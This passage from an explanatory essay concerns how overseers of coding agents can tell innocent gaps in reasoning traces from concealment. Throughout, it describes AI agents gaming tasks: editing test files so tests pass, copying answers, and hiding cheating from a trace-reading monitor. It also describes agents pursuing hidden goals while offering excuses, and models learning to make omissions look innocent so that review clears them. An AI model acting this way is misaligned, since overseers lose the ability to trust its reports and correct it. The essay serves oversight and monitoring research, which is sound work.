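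Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for coding agents. A developer could estimate them with planted cases, but the honest traces in the comparison should be ones the overseer has already flagged. A judge that rarely objects to ordinary honest traces may object to many of the flagged ones, because they contain whatever led the overseer to flag them.

### Two tests of the same trace

The calculation that reached 70 per cent assumed that the second test was independent of the first, but tests on the same trace rarely are. If two judges both tend to distrust missing steps, and the first wrongly suspects an honest trace with a missing step, the second probably will too.

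Suppose the second judge normally suspects 50 per cent of concealing traces and 10 per cent of honest ones, a ratio of 5. It might suspect 40 per cent of the honest traces that the first judge also suspected. If its rate for concealing traces stays at 50 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.25, and its suspicion raises the probability of concealment from 32 per cent to only 37 per cent, rather than to 70 per cent.

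Asking the agent to explain the gap has the same weakness, since it will build its explanation from the same text. The essay on warning shots describes independent evidence as "evidence that doesn't share confounds". The agent's log and a rerun with different documentation come closer to that, because a terse trace affects neither. But reruns share a weakness too, because an agent that recognises tests might behave well in all of them. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action.

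### Preventing the false alarm

A developer can avoid many doubtful cases by changing how the agent reports its decisions and how the overseer reports its verdicts. The evidence for these changes is uneven.

Having the model **state its decision in a fixed tag** has the best support, since it removed nearly all the apparent mismatches between decision and move in Wang's poker games. A coding agent could write a line naming the file and the purpose before each edit. But DeepSeek-Reasoner sometimes finished its turn before writing the tag, so an overseer shouldn't treat a missing tag as a sign of concealment.

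Having to write such a line may also change what the agent does. In one of the essay's ten cases, Kimi K2 Thinking often copied answers from the problems it was meant to learn from. It stopped when the system around it made it write after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. This is welcome in ordinary use, but a developer therefore can't add the line afterwards to find out what an earlier run was doing.

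Haiku's restatements of its inputs and the rule let Wang tell its bad estimates from its failures to apply the rule. A coding agent could likewise state what the documentation requires, what the test expects, and which takes priority, so that the overseer could check each statement separately. The evidence comes only from poker, and Wang warns that asking for this detail may alter the behaviour under study.

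Requiring an overseer to name a cause gives the developer something to test, and allowing it to answer "cannot tell" means it doesn't have to guess. There seems to be no direct evidence that either practice reduces false alarms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for scheming in public reports of AI incidents, told its classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. That is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating a public count, but in an overseer it would group doubtful cases with innocent ones, and nobody would look at them again. The paper also notes that ordinary error becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models become more capable.

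Some evidence supports offering the agent a similar way out. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. When agents could stop and ask for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Making the test files read-only helped more with Opus, which cheated mainly by editing them, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised the tests.

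**A second review before training.** No published experiment seems to measure how much a second review helps, but the invented figures illustrate the trade-off. If the developer penalised every flag, 1,888 honest traces would lose reward. If it penalised only traces for which two independent tests pointed to concealment, with the ratios of 10 and 5 above, about 11 honest traces and only 27 of the 90 concealing ones would lose reward. The other 63 would go unpenalised, so the developer should at least leave doubtful traces out of training instead of rewarding them. The second reviewer should work from the log where possible, without seeing the first verdict. Close review takes so much labour that it is practical only if the overseer raises few false alarms.

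### The argument against excuses

A mismatch with an innocent cause can still be dangerous, which may make the search for such causes seem misguided. Barez and colleagues accept, in the current version of their paper, that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but they reply that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". They are partly concerned with how people use traces. Of 35 papers on medical AI in their survey, 14 built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. A doctor who relies on such a trace faces the same danger whether the model left something out by accident or on purpose.

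They also reject the defence that people, too, give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning. In critical work, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's trace without checking it. Training can also teach a model to separate what it computes from what it writes, which doesn't normally happen to people.

Omitting the real reason is also arguably worse than adding irrelevant material, because a careful overseer may still find the real reason among ten irrelevant ones but can't recover it from a trace that leaves it out. This argument is persuasive if the overseer has only the trace, but less so if it can also check a log. And a false reason can do more harm than a gap, because the reader is less likely to question it. For example, Gemini reported that its code followed the specification, so the reader had no cause to question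 it.

A gap in a model's written reasoning can have an innocent cause and still hide misconduct. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems with the answer planted in the prompt, so the model learned to use the answer instead of solving the problem. When the prompt gave the answer as a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, a larger model reading the trace could catch the cheating. When the prompt gave it as 12, the larger model missed the cheating, because the small model had nothing to work out and so no need to write anything.

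Innocence and safety are therefore separate questions. The reason content is missing matters when the developer decides whether to penalise the model or trust it less. But a mismatch with a harmless cause is still unsafe if an overseer needed the missing content. In a related distinction, Barez and colleagues call a trace with a hidden shortcut "lossy, not false" and useful once validated, and a trace with a silent correction partly useful. They call a trace that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading.

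A list of accepted excuses can also protect the models that an overseer most needs to catch. In the invented example, the test pointed to innocence for 24 per cent of the 90 concealing traces. A developer who closed every case with that result would clear about 22 concealing traces and 1,510 honest ones. If the model then learned to make its omissions look like unwritten steps, so that 60 per cent of its concealing traces passed, the developer would clear 54. Only about 3.5 per cent of cleared cases would still involve concealment, so the developer might not notice that it was clearing most of the concealing traces.

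Models already give excuses that an overseer might accept. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested five agents for scheming and found that they justified pursuing a hidden goal as a benefit to the user or as professional conduct. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, some agents argued that the test was wrong, and they were right every time. An overseer that accepted this as a complete explanation would have cleared them, even though they had broken an explicit instruction. According to the essay on warning shots, a capable misaligned model is likely to choose situations where it can plausibly deny wrongdoing.

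An excuse should therefore lower a case's priority without closing it permanently. The developer can review a random sample of excused cases, plant known cases of concealment among them, and count how often it accepts each excuse for each model. If the coding agent turns out to have corrected a faulty test and left a step out of its written reasoning, the developer has no reason to penalise it for hiding the edit. But the developer should make it state a reason before it changes another test, because its next unexplained edit could change a correct one.
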